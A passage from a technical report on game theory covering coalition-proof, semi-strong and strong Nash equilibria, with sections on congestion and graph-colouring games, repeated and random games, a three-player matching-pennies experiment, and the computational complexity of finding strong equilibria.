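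But suppose players 1 and 2 toss one fair coin to decide which face they both show, while player 3 tosses another. Everyone expects to break even. If players 1 and 2 show different faces, both lose, so neither gains by deviating alone. They cannot gain by deviating together either, because player 3 is equally likely to show heads or tails. Player 3 does equally well with either face. No profitable coalition can include player 3, who loses whenever the others win. The agreement therefore withstands every joint deviation, not just the self-enforcing ones. Moreno and Wooders prove that it is the game's only coalition-proof agreement when signals are allowed.

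Signals can also rule out an equilibrium. In the market-entry game from the second section, two firms each enter with probability ½ and have an expected payoff of −½. This is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, because in each of the other two Nash equilibria one firm gets −1. But if the firms first announce their intentions, they can follow a plan that is better for both and that neither has a reason to break. So neither set of coalition-proof equilibria, with or without signals, contains the other.

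Several authors published versions with signals in the mid-1990s. They differ on the two points that Heitzig and Simmons use to classify them.

| Version | When the coalition plans | New signal allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno and Wooders (1996) | Before | Yes |
| Milgrom and Roberts (1996) | Before | Yes |
| Ray (1996) | Before | No |
| Einy and Peleg (1995) | After | Yes |

Milgrom and Roberts also allow for some coalitions being unable to form, perhaps because their members cannot communicate. In Ray's version, the players can coordinate only through a device fixed in advance, which suits situations where they have no other way to coordinate.

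Moreno and Wooders use the game of chicken to show why the timing matters.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks one of the three cells other than (Bottom, Right), each with probability ⅓, and privately tells each player which action to take. Neither player can gain by disobeying, and each expects 5. In a second lottery, the mediator picks (Top, Left) with probability ½ and the other two of these cells with probability ¼ each. The players would still obey, and each would expect 5.25. If they can talk before the mediator gives any instructions, both will want to switch to the second lottery, so the first is not coalition-proof in Moreno and Wooders's sense.

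If the players can talk only after receiving their signals, the first lottery survives. A row player told to choose Bottom knows that the column player will choose Left, so he expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and has no reason to agree to any change. Einy and Peleg count a deviation only if it benefits every member whatever signals they have received, so the first lottery is coalition-proof in their sense. Moreno and Wooders object that players who can talk beforehand will already have agreed on the better lottery. Planning beforehand seems the natural assumption for a committee that meets before a vote.

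### When a coalition-proof equilibrium must exist

Moreno and Wooders also give a condition that guarantees a coalition-proof equilibrium exists for any number of players, with or without signals. An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the other players do. We delete all such actions, then any that are strictly dominated in the remaining game, and so on until no strictly dominated actions remain. If one of the remaining profiles is at least as good for every player as all the others, it is coalition-proof.

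A group's self-enforcing deviation cannot use a deleted action, because the member assigned that action would gain by switching to another. Every such deviation therefore leads to one of the remaining profiles, none of which makes anyone better off.

The condition always holds if only one profile remains. This happens in the coin game, where (C, C) was stable when players could only toss separate coins but not when they could share one. The column player's A and the row player's B are dominated, and once these are removed, only (C, C) survives. So (C, C) is coalition-proof even if the players can share a coin. Tossing a coin between (A, A) and (B, B) would give both players a higher payoff, but the plan would not last because it requires each player to choose a dominated action half the time. In this game, whether players randomise independently or together therefore affects the stability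 of (C, C) only if one counts plans that the players would break.

Milgrom and Roberts independently proved similar results for games in which players want to choose higher actions when others do, as when firms match each other's price increases. If each player also benefits from the others' higher actions, the highest Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof.

### An experiment with three-player matching pennies

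In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders (1998) had people play three-player matching pennies for money. They replaced heads and tails with circle and square so the labels would not suggest tossing a coin. If all three players chose the same shape, the Blue and Red players earned $7.50 each and the White player earned nothing. Otherwise, White earned $15 and the other two earned nothing.

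Before choosing, the players typed messages to each other for 15 minutes. Each player's screen had a public window and a private one for each of the other two players. The players were anonymous, so nobody could punish a broken promise or arrange to share the winnings later. Each person played only once.

In the 69 games, Blue and Red chose the same shape 59 times and won 31 times (45%). Their expected win rate would have been 25% if the players had tossed separate fair coins, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and 50% if Blue and Red had shared a coin. The observed rate was not significantly different from 50%. Statistical tests strongly rejected the hypothesis that all three players chose independently, but showed no sign of a link between White's choices and those of either opponent. These results fit the coalition-proof agreement, in which Blue and Red act as one player and White cannot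 predict them.

The agreement alone cannot explain the ten games in which Blue and Red chose different shapes, so Moreno and Wooders read the messages to find out why. In four games, Blue or Red had proposed a last-minute change, and in three, a player had not chosen the agreed shape. In the one conversation they print in full, Blue and Red debate whether to tell White the truth as reverse psychology. Red then insists on circle and Blue agrees, but Red chooses square.

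To allow for such mistakes, Moreno and Wooders assumed that each player sometimes picks a shape at random instead of the intended one. With an estimated error rate of about 16%, the coalition-proof agreement fitted the data well. No mixture of the three Nash equilibria fitted the data well, even with an error rate of 54%.

| Hypothesis, allowing for errors | Test statistic | Rejected at the 5% level if above |
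|---|---|---|
| Coalition-proof agreement with a shared signal | 4.42 | 12.59 |
| Mixture of the three Nash equilibria | 34.61 | 9.49 |

People made fewer mistakes with practice. In five further sessions, they played three times, each time with new partners. Blue and Red failed to match in 12 of 89 first games (the original 69 plus the first games of these sessions), but in only 1 of 40 later games.

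The experiment is good evidence that people who can talk will correlate their choices. It provides little evidence about whether they disregard deviations that would not last, which is what distinguishes coalition-proof from strong equilibrium. Blue and Red always won or lost together, so neither had any reason to betray the other, and the agreement they reached withstands every joint deviation. Distinguishing the two concepts would require a game in which a coalition's members are tempted to cheat each other.

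### Semi-strong equilibrium

Checking whether a deviation is self-enforcing can take many steps, because each further deviation has to pass the same test. Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz proposed a simpler rule in 2005. They count a joint deviation only if it is a Nash equilibrium among the coalition's members, with everyone else's strategies fixed, so that no single member would gain by deviating again. A profile is a semi-strong Nash equilibrium if no coalition has such a deviation that benefits all its members.

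Every self-enforcing deviation meets this condition, so a semi-strong equilibrium is always coalition-proof. With two players the concepts are the same, because the only smaller groups are single players. With three they can differ. In the earlier game with actions A and B, everyone choosing B is coalition-proof but not semi-strong. All three players gain by moving to A, and no one would then deviate alone. This rules out B as a semi-strong equilibrium, even though two of the players would then deviate from A together. The game has no semi-strong equilibrium.

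*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows that adding actions to a game can make any of its Nash equilibria semi-strong. The paper's example uses the three pirates from the first section, two of whom could gain by defecting together when all three were cooperating. It gives each pirate the additional option to betray. If one pirate cooperates, one defects and one betrays, the traitor takes all 300 coins. If two betray, they kill each other and the third takes everything. Two pirates who plan to defect together now each have a reason to betray the other, so their plan would not last and cooperation by all three is semi-strong.

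Their theorem covers every finite game and every Nash equilibrium, including mixed ones. The added actions leave the payoffs from the original actions unchanged, and no other Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game is better for any player than the chosen one. The number of actions each player needs grows only moderately with the size of the original game. (If players have private information that is correlated between them, the last guarantee is slightly weaker, and one player may prefer another equilibrium.)

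Geffner and Tennenholtz sketch a simple method for a pure equilibrium that gives each player one extra action, "report". A lone reporter earns more than any payoff in the original game if someone else has departed from the equilibrium, and less than any original payoff if nobody has. Players who departed get less than any original payoff if someone reports, as do all the reporters if there are two or more. Players who kept to the equilibrium get their equilibrium payoff. If a coalition agrees on a fixed joint action that benefits all its members, none of them can be reporting, so any of them would gain by reporting the others.

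This argument overlooks plans in which the coalition randomises. Suppose the original game is the following, and the equilibrium to protect is (Keep, Keep).

| | Keep | Depart |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Depart** | 1, 4 | 5, 5 |

With the extra action, a player who reports alone gets 6 if the other player departs and 0 if the other player keeps. If both players choose among Keep, Depart and Report with equal probability, each action has an expected payoff of 2. This is a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, and both players prefer it to (Keep, Keep), so (Keep, Keep) is not semi-strong.

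For mixed equilibria, Geffner and Tennenholtz use a more elaborate method, because an unexpected action may be a legitimate result of randomising. Each player chooses one of their original actions and can also bet on what the others will do. A correct bet rewards the bettor and punishes the player whose action it predicted, while an incorrect bet penalises the bettor. Geffner and Tennenholtz set the stakes so that whenever a deviation would benefit a whole coalition, at least one member gains by betting on the others or by changing strategy because of their bets.

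A designer can use such additions to protect a bad equilibrium as well as a good one. In the first section's coordination game, the theorem allows (A, A), which gives each player 1, to become semi-strong. The players could still get 2 each by choosing B together, but with the right additions that agreement would no longer be self-enforcing.

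## Kinds of games that have strong equilibria

Many games have no strong equilibrium, but some kinds always have one because of their structure. The best-known examples are congestion games, in which a resource such as a road gets worse as more players use it. Many votes with a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, also have a strong equilibrium. The guarantee often covers only pure deviations, and many of these equilibria are no longer stable once coalitions can randomise.

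### Congestion games

In a congestion game, each action is a set of resources, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. A player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources in their set. Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every such game has a pure Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player uses exactly one resource, and its cost never falls when more players use it.

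Suppose four commuters each choose between a train that always takes 45 minutes and a road that takes 10 minutes for every car on it. If two take the train and two drive, the train passengers each travel for 45 minutes and the drivers for 20. The two train passengers can both gain by switching to the road, and then everyone takes 40 minutes. This raises the total travel time from 130 minutes to 160, so a change that benefits every member of a coalition need not lower the total.

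However, it always lowers the list of costs sorted from highest to lowest. We compare two lists by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on. Here the list falls from (45, 45, 20, 20) to (40, 40, 40, 40).

To prove this in general, suppose a joint deviation benefits every member of a coalition, and let $h$ be the highest cost that any member had before deviating.

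1. After the deviation, every member's cost is below $h$.
2. An outsider's cost rises only if a member has joined the outsider's resource. The two then have the same cost, so it is below $h$.
3. Any player whose cost is now $h$ or more is therefore an outsider whose cost has not risen.
4. Before the deviation, these outsiders had costs at least as high as now, and at least one member also had a cost of $h$. The sorted list has therefore fallen.

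A finite game has finitely many pure profiles, so the sorted list cannot fall forever. If coalitions keep improving, they eventually reach a profile that no coalition can improve on, which is a strong equilibrium against pure deviations. The profile with the lowest sorted list is always such an equilibrium.

Holzman and Law-Yone observed in 1997 that when each player uses one resource, every pure Nash equilibrium is strong. Suppose a coalition deviates from such an equilibrium and all its members gain. If some resource gained users, a member switched to it, and that member's cost is now at least what it would have been had they switched alone. Switching alone would not have been an improvement, so that member did not gain, contradicting the assumption. Therefore no resource gained users, and since every player still uses one resource, none lost users. The total cost and the outsiders' costs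 are then unchanged, so the members' combined cost is unchanged and they cannot all have gained.

### Taking turns on the train

In the commuting game, driving is always faster than the train, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to drive. This equilibrium is strong against pure deviations because anyone who switches to the train spends 45 minutes instead of 40.

But the commuters can all do better by drawing lots each day to decide who takes the train. The other three then drive in 30 minutes, and each commuter's expected time is $(45 + 3 \times 30)/4 = 33.75$ minutes. They also do better if each independently takes the train with probability 0.4, which gives an expected time of 34.8 minutes. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium if coalitions can randomise in either way.

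Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz give a two-player example in which the first resource costs 2 for a lone user and 4 each for two, while the second costs 5 for a lone user and 10 each for two. Both players always prefer the first resource, so each incurs a cost of 4. If they toss a coin to decide who uses the second, their expected costs fall to 3.5 each. If they randomise separately with equal probabilities, the best they can do is to use the second resource with probability 1/14 each, which lowers the expected cost only to about 3.96.

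They also show that whenever there are at least two players and two possible actions, some choice of costs leaves the game without any equilibrium that withstands correlated deviations. Therefore, in games where congestion makes resources worse, the structure of the actions alone cannot guarantee such an equilibrium.

### Players who use several resources

A congestion game may have no strong equilibrium if players can use more than one resource, even when coalitions can deviate only to pure strategies. Suppose a fishing ground yields 3 to a company that has it to itself and 1 each to two companies that share it. The first company can fish in the north only or in both grounds, and the second can fish in the south only or in both.

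| | South only | Both grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **North only** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Both grounds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Holzman and Law-Yone identified the pattern that makes such games possible, in which one action uses both of two resources, another uses the first without the second, and a third uses the second without the first. If the available actions don't contain this pattern and resources get worse with use, every game built on those actions has a strong equilibrium, but if the actions do contain it, some game built on them has none.

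A congestion game always has a strong equilibrium if each player's cost is that of their most expensive resource instead of the sum over their resources, whatever sets of resources the actions use. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009) prove this in *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* and call these games bottleneck congestion games. They apply naturally to communication networks, where a connection's performance depends closely on its most congested link.

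The sorted-list argument still works with one small change. If an outsider's cost rises, a member must have joined the resource that is now the most expensive one the outsider uses. That member's new cost is at least as high as the outsider's, and it is below $h$.

The profile with the lowest sorted list also has the lowest possible highest cost, and no other pure profile helps some players without harming others. Either improvement would lower the list. Harks and colleagues also show that if coalitions can't keep improving forever in a finite game, some number assigned to each profile falls with every improvement. In games with a sorted list, this number can be the sum of all the costs, each raised to a power high enough that the highest costs dominate. In the commuting game, the twelfth power is enough.

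### Resources that improve with use

Some resources get better as more people use them, for instance because the users share a fixed cost. If each player uses one such resource, a strong equilibrium again exists. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz find one by choosing the resource that would cost the least per person if everyone who could use it did, and assigning all those players to it. They then repeat this with the remaining players and resources.

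Players in the first group already have the lowest possible cost, so none of them would join a deviation that must benefit all its members. With the first group's choices fixed, the second group has the lowest cost still available, so its members would not join either, and the same argument applies to each later group. Not every Nash equilibrium is strong, though. If two players share a resource that costs 2 in total when they could share one that costs 1, neither gains by switching alone, but both gain by switching together.

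In these games, a coalition cannot use a lottery to upset a pure strong equilibrium. Suppose a lottery did benefit every member, and consider the member with the lowest cost at the equilibrium. In at least one outcome of the lottery, this member has an even lower cost while using some resource, perhaps with other members. This member and any others sharing the resource could switch to it for certain while the rest of the coalition kept their original choices. The resource would have at least as many users as in the lottery's outcome, so each of those switching would have a lower cost than anyone in the coalition had at the equilibrium. They would all gain from a pure deviation, so the original outcome could not have been a strong equilibrium.

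When sharing makes resources cheaper and players can use several at once, guaranteeing a strong equilibrium requires stricter conditions than when resources get worse with use. Suppose each of two resources costs a player 3 to use alone and 1 to share. One player must use the first resource and may add the second, while the other must use the second and may add the first. Whatever the other does, each player saves money by using only the required resource, so both pay 3. They would pay only 2 each if both used both resources, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

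Such conflicts disappear when all players have the same set of actions. They can then all choose the action that costs least when everyone chooses it, and no outcome of the game gives any player a lower cost. This is why *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games* lists the existence of a strong equilibrium as trivial on every network if travellers share an origin and a destination and costs fall with use. If costs rise with use, only some networks guarantee a strong equilibrium.

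### Graph colouring

In a graph-colouring game, each player chooses one of $k$ colours, and their payoff is the number of neighbours with a different colour. For example, the players could be radio transmitters choosing channels, where neighbours interfere if they choose the same one. A colouring is optimal if it maximises the total payoff, and so has the fewest conflicts (pairs of neighbours with the same colour).

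Every optimal colouring is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who gained by changing colour alone would reduce the number of conflicts. For a coalition, the accounting is different, because removing a conflict between two members benefits both of them. If $C$ is the number of neighbouring pairs with different colours, then

$$\text{change in } C = \text{total gain of the members} - \text{conflicts removed within the coalition}.$$

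With two colours, every optimal colouring is strong against pure deviations. If a coalition deviates, we can ignore any members who keep their colour, and the rest all switch to the other one. Members who shared a colour still do, so the switch removes no conflicts within the coalition. If every member gained, $C$ would therefore rise, which is impossible at an optimal colouring.

The result does not extend to randomised deviations. Three players who are all neighbours, choosing between two colours, are in the same position as the three equal jobs on two machines in the second section. The two who share a colour can both gain by tossing a coin to decide which of them switches.

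With three or more colours, a coalition can remove conflicts among its own members. Researchers had conjectured that every optimal colouring was still a strong equilibrium if all conflicts mattered equally, and had proved this for coalitions of up to seven players. In *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, Gogoi (2026) disproved the conjecture with a coalition of sixteen, in a counterexample developed in dialogue with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

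In the three-colour version, the coalition consists of four groups, A to D, of four players each. The 75 outsiders form three blocks of 25. Each outsider neighbours everyone in the other two blocks, so each block has its own colour.

| Group | Change of colour | Conflicts per member before | Conflicts per member after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 to 3 | 4, with D | 3, with outsiders |
| **B** | 2 to 1 | 1, with an outsider | 0 |
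| **C** | 3 to 2 | 1, with an outsider | 0 |
| **D** | 1 to 2 | 4, with A | 3, with outsiders |

The groups have to move together because each needs a colour that another group is using. A can profit from moving to colour 3 only if C leaves it, because members of A have neighbours in C. C and D can share colour 2 because they are not neighbours, but only if B leaves it. B, in turn, can move to colour 1 only if A and D leave it.

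Each member gains 1. The coalition removes 16 conflicts between A and D and creates 16 new ones with outsiders, so the total stays at 24. The members still gain because removing an internal conflict benefits two of them, while a new conflict with an outsider harms only one.

Gogoi proves that the original colouring is optimal by showing that no colouring has fewer than 24 conflicts. If the three blocks of outsiders did not each have their own colour, there would be at least 25 conflicts among the outsiders alone. Once the blocks' colours are fixed, each coalition member has six outside neighbours whose colour is neither the member's old colour nor its new one. Choosing that colour would cause at least six conflicts, while one of the other two always causes at most five. Counting the remaining possibilities gives a minimum of 24.

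The counterexample does not settle whether every such game has a strong equilibrium or whether some optimal colouring is always strong, and Gogoi leaves both questions open. But in this game, the colouring that the coalition moves to is a strong equilibrium. The following argument is this report's own.

After the move, only six outsiders have conflicts and could gain. Any of them who changed colour would conflict with at least 22 members of another block, so no outsider would join a deviation. The sixteen have no conflicts left among themselves. By the equation above, they could all gain only if $C$ rose, which is impossible because the new colouring is also optimal.

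Optimal colourings are always strong if no player has more than $2k - 1$ neighbours. Each player has at most one neighbour with the same colour, since otherwise another colour would be better. A coalition of $s$ players therefore has at most $s/2$ internal conflicts. If every member gained by deviating, their total gain would be at least $s$, because payoffs are whole numbers. They could gain this much without raising $C$ only by removing at least $s$ internal conflicts, which is more than they have.

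### Continuous strategies and concave payoffs

Nessah and Tian (2009), in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, give conditions under which a game has a strong equilibrium when players choose from a continuous range of options, such as production levels. The strategy sets must be closed, bounded and convex. Payoffs must be continuous and concave, meaning that the payoff from an average of two strategy profiles is at least the average of their payoffs.

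The further condition, which they call coalition consistency in the 2014 journal version, concerns the coalitions' best replies. Each coalition $S$ has fixed weights $\lambda_i^S \ge 0$ on its members, summing to 1. For every profile $x$ there must be a single profile $z$ such that, for every coalition $S$ at once,

$$z_S \ \text{ maximises } \ \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i^S\, u_i(y_S, x_{-S}) \ \text{ over all } y_S.$$

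This gives us a set of replies that suit every coalition, which we lacked when we tried to extend Nash's proof to coalitions. Coalition consistency ensures that the set is never empty, and concavity ensures that it is convex. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a profile $x$ that is among the replies to itself. No joint deviation from $x$ can benefit every member of a coalition, because it would raise the coalition's weighted sum, which $x$ already maximizes given the other players' strategies.

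The condition is hard to satisfy. The coalition of all players has no outsiders, so $z$ must maximise the group's weighted payoff whatever $x$ is. If only one profile maximises it, each player's strategy in that profile must be a best reply to everything the others could do.

In the fourth section's game, two players each choose one coordinate of a point, and each loses the squared distance from that point to their favourite. The payoffs are concave, but the equilibrium is usually inefficient, so concavity alone is not enough for a strong equilibrium. With favourites at (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.9), however, the condition holds if the pair's weight is all on player 2. Player 1 chooses 0.5 and player 2 chooses 0.9, which gives player 2 the highest possible payoff, so the equilibrium is strong.

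In a game with concave payoffs, a coalition cannot upset a pure strong equilibrium by using a lottery, because it could replace the lottery with the average of its outcomes and no member would do worse. In the last example, a coin toss between the two favourite points gives each player an average loss of 0.18, while the point halfway between them gives each a loss of only 0.09.

Mixed strategies also form a continuous range, but they rarely make payoffs concave. With two players who have two actions each, a player's expected payoff has the form

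$$a + bp + cq + dpq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the players' first actions. It is linear in $p$ and in $q$ separately. But if $d$ is positive, it curves upwards when $p$ and $q$ rise together, and if $d$ is negative, it curves upwards when one rises and the other falls. A concave function never curves upwards, so $d$ must be zero. For example, if both players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, they get 1 by both choosing heads or both choosing tails, but only ½ at the midpoint where each tosses a fair coin.

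With more players or actions, expected payoffs are likewise concave only if the effect of one player's action never depends on what another player does. Even then, there may be no strong equilibrium. Suppose each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 3. Their payoffs are linear, but each does better by not paying, and both would be better off if both paid than if neither did.

### Repeated games

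An infinitely repeated game can have a strong equilibrium even when the single game has none. When players care about their average payoff, the strong equilibria of the repeated game correspond to the acceptable payoffs of the single game, by Aumann's theorem from the first section. A list of payoffs, one for each player, is acceptable if the players can achieve it and if, for every coalition, the players outside it have a strategy that prevents its members from all getting more. The coalition of all players has no outsiders, so acceptability also requires that no strategy of the whole group gives everyone more.

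To support an acceptable payoff, the players follow a plan that produces it on average. If some players deviate, the others switch permanently to the strategy that prevents that coalition from profiting. Any gains the deviators made before the switch don't affect their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. Conversely, if a payoff is not acceptable, some coalition has a profitable reply to anything the outsiders do, and it can use one in every round.

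In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, either player can hold the other to a payoff of 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and no lottery over the outcomes in the table is better for both. Permanent cooperation, backed by the threat of permanent defection, is therefore a strong equilibrium of the repeated game. The threat may not be credible, because after a defection both players would prefer to return to cooperation.

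Every two-player game has an acceptable payoff. At a Nash equilibrium of the single game, each player's strategy prevents the other from getting more than the equilibrium payoff. If some lottery over joint actions is better for both players, they can choose an efficient lottery that is also better for both. Each can still threaten to play the equilibrium strategy, which would hold the other to less than the lottery gives.

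With three players, repetition may not help. In the previous section's game of choosing partners, some pair can always gain by naming each other, as in the single game, and the third player cannot stop them from doing so in every round. In Ali and Liu's example, roommates with similar preferences could deter such a departure only because a departing pair could not commit to staying together, whereas Aumann's definition assumes that it can.

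In Aumann's original theorem, coalition members may correlate their choices, both when they deviate and when they punish others. Correlation can determine whether an acceptable payoff exists. In the three-player coin game from the previous section, players 1 and 2 each bet player 3 a penny that all the coins will match. If players 1 and 2 share a coin toss, they can hold player 3 to an average of zero, and player 3 can hold them to an average of zero by tossing a fair coin. Zero for everyone is then the only acceptable payoff.

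If players 1 and 2 must randomise separately, they cannot hold player 3 below 1. Any acceptable payoff must therefore give player 3 at least 1, and players 1 and 2 at most −½ each. But players 1 and 2 can always break even by both choosing the face that player 3 is more likely to show, so no payoff is acceptable.

Aumann showed in 1960 that in games of perfect information, where players move in turn and know all earlier moves, the acceptable payoffs are the same with and without correlation. The players also do not need to randomise in the repeated game, since they can alternate between fixed actions in the right proportions. Alternating fails in matching pennies, where the players move simultaneously and an opponent could exploit any fixed schedule.

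### Random games

We can draw a game's payoffs at random to see how common strong equilibria are in games without special structure. In such games, we need to consider only pure strong equilibria, by Braggion and colleagues' result. Cohen (1998) studied how often a pure Nash equilibrium of a random game is efficient, meaning that no other cell of the payoff table is better for every player. *How Often Should One Cooperate?* (Taylor, 2010) presents and extends Cohen's results.

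For two players with $m$ actions each, the probability that a given pure Nash equilibrium is efficient is

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 m^2 x^{m-1} y^{m-1}\,\bigl[1-(1-x)(1-y)\bigr]^{(m-1)^2}\,dx\,dy.$$

Here $x$ is the probability that a random payoff is lower than the row player's equilibrium payoff, and $y$ is the same for the column player. The factors before the bracket arise because each equilibrium payoff is the best of $m$ draws. Neither player can gain alone, so only the $(m-1)^2$ cells where both players' actions differ from the equilibrium could be better for both. Each of these cells is better for both with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$.

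The probability of efficiency is 8/9 with two actions each and about 0.80 with three, and it approaches about 0.60 as the number of actions grows. Cooperation therefore becomes more valuable in larger games. But for any fixed number of players, the probability of efficiency is still at least $1/e$, about 0.37, in the limit of many actions.

In a two-player game, a pure profile is strong against pure deviations exactly when it is an efficient pure Nash equilibrium. When each player has two actions, 12.5% of random games have no pure Nash equilibrium. About 5% have only one, and it is inefficient, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The other 83% have an equilibrium that is strong in this sense.

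Dresher (1968) proved in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games* that the probability that a random game has a pure Nash equilibrium tends to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as the game gets larger. A random game has one pure Nash equilibrium on average, and a large two-player random game has about 0.60 strong ones on average, so the probability that it has at least one strong equilibrium is at most about 60%.

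If the two players always receive the same payoff, however, the cell with the highest payoff is a strong equilibrium, even if coalitions can use lotteries. But most pure Nash equilibria may still be inefficient. When each player has ten actions, Taylor's formulas give an average of about 5.3 pure Nash equilibria, of which only one is efficient.

With many players, efficiency for the whole group is weak evidence that an equilibrium is strong. Cohen found that if all players have the same number of actions, a pure Nash equilibrium becomes almost certain to be efficient as the number of players grows, because any other cell is unlikely to benefit everyone. But smaller coalitions also have more opportunities to deviate. The following calculations extend Cohen's method to all coalitions, for a given pure Nash equilibrium when each player has two actions.

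| Players | Probability that it is efficient for the whole group | Probability that it is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 70.1% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | under 31% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.3% |

The last two limits on strength need only coalitions of two players. If we divide 100 players into 50 separate pairs, the probability that a given pair cannot gain by deviating together is 8/9. These events are independent across pairs, so the probability that none of the 50 pairs can gain is $(8/9)^{50}$, or about 0.28%.

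All these figures are for pure deviations only. If coalitions can also use lotteries, strong equilibria are even rarer, and how much rarer depends on the distribution of the payoffs. For pure deviations, any continuous distribution gives the same figures, because only the players' rankings of the outcomes matter.

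## Computing strong equilibria and the least unstable outcome

For games without a helpful structure, finding out whether a strong equilibrium exists takes computation. With a fixed number of players, an algorithm can check reasonably fast whether a given profile is a strong equilibrium. But nobody knows a fast method that finds a strong equilibrium in every game that has one, even with two players.

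### Checking a profile

A profile that is stable against every fixed joint action may still be unstable when a coalition randomises, as (C, C) was in the mixing game. A coalition can randomise in infinitely many ways.

Gatti and colleagues turn this into a minmax problem. Suppose a coalition $S$ considers switching from $x$ to $y_S$. Each member's shortfall is their old payoff minus their new one, so a member who gains has a negative shortfall. The coalition tries to make the largest shortfall as small as possible:

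$$\gamma = \min_{y_S}\ \max_{i \in S}\ \bigl[u_i(x) - u_i(y_S, x_{-S})\bigr].$$

The coalition can always keep to $x$, so $\gamma$ is never above zero. It is below zero exactly when some deviation benefits every member. For the pair of players at (C, C) in the mixing game, $\gamma$ is −1.5, because both can raise their payoffs from 1 to 2.5. In the coin game it is zero.

The weights test in the second section used a similar problem, but there the coalition could correlate its choices. The minimax theorem does not apply when members randomise independently, so Gatti and colleagues instead use a result by Hansen, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen that no member of a coalition of $k$ players needs to mix more than $k$ actions.

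We can show this by changing one member's strategy at a time while holding the others fixed. Each of that member's actions produces a list of $k$ gains, one for each person in the coalition, which we can plot as a point in $k$ dimensions. Mixing actions averages these points. From any average, we can raise all $k$ gains equally until we reach the boundary of the set of averages, and every boundary point is an average of at most $k$ of the original points. The member can therefore switch to a mix of at most $k$ actions without making anyone in the coalition worse off.

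The algorithm tries every way of giving each coalition member $k$ actions to mix. For each one, it checks whether any probabilities satisfy a system of polynomial inequalities. Known methods can do this in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) when the number of unknowns is fixed. The algorithm repeats this for every coalition.

With two players and 50 actions each, there are about 1.5 million cases for the pair. With three players, there are about 7.5 trillion for the coalition of all three. The check is therefore polynomial only for a fixed number of players, and it can be impractical even then.

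Checking is simpler if the members of a coalition can use a shared coin to coordinate their random choices, because the weights test is then a linear programme for each coalition, meaning a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Standard algorithms solve such problems quickly.

### Searching with two players

If each of two players has $m$ actions, there are only $m^2$ pure profiles, and we can check them all. But each player has $2^m - 1$ possible supports, so trying every combination of supports soon becomes impossible. The search algorithm of Gatti and colleagues avoids this where it can:

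1. Find any Nash equilibrium.
2. Check whether it is strong, and stop if it is.
3. If it is not, the check yields a joint strategy that is better for both players, with payoffs $v_1$ and $v_2$. The two players could switch to this strategy from any profile, so a strong equilibrium must give player 1 at least $v_1$ or player 2 at least $v_2$.
4. Add this requirement and look for another Nash equilibrium. If there is none, the game has no strong equilibrium.

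In the mixing game, the algorithm might find (C, C) first. If the check then yields the half-half profile, which gives each player 2.5, the new requirement rules out both (C, C) and the equilibrium that gives each player 5/7. The only Nash equilibrium left is the half-half profile, which is strong. With three players, the payoffs two of them can get depend on the third player's strategy, so one failed profile would rule out much less.

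Gatti and colleagues tested the algorithm on GAMUT, a standard collection of game generators. They used 14 kinds of two-player game, with 20 games of each kind and 50 actions per player. Of these 280 games, 155 had a strong equilibrium, and all 155 had a pure one. Mixed strong equilibria appeared only in wars of attrition, and only alongside pure ones.

The measure-zero theorem predicts this result for games with independently drawn payoffs. None of the more structured games was an exception, although they could have been.

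Proving that a game has no strong equilibrium often took much longer than finding one. In one kind of game with random payoffs, the average time was 54 seconds when a strong equilibrium existed and about 11 hours when none did.

Checking the pure profiles would have been enough for the GAMUT games, so Gatti and colleagues also generated games whose only strong equilibrium was mixed. Their algorithm solved games with 100 actions per player within 150 seconds, while listing all the Nash equilibria and checking each one did not finish within a day for games with 50. The algorithm's running time still rose exponentially with the number of actions the players mixed over in the strong equilibrium.

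### The worst case with two players

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. If any of them had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in NP would have one, but most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem does.

*New complexity results about Nash equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2008) shows that deciding whether a two-player game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete, even if the game is symmetric. Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is trivial, because one always does, although finding one is also thought to be hard.

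For two players, the strong equilibrium itself can serve as the short proof. Once we fix the supports, the conditions for a Nash equilibrium are linear, and each player's payoff depends only on the other's probabilities. We can therefore choose each player's probabilities to give the other the highest payoff these conditions allow. If the original equilibrium was strong, the new one is too, because neither player's payoff has fallen. Linear programming gives these probabilities as fractions of manageable length.

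### Irrational probabilities with three players

Gatti and colleagues concluded in 2013 that finding a strong equilibrium is in NP for any fixed number of players, since a computer can check a proposed equilibrium in polynomial time. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020) pointed out the error in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*. The check requires rational probabilities, and a three-player game may have strong equilibria but none with rational probabilities. Even if one does have rational probabilities, writing them down may take exponentially many digits.

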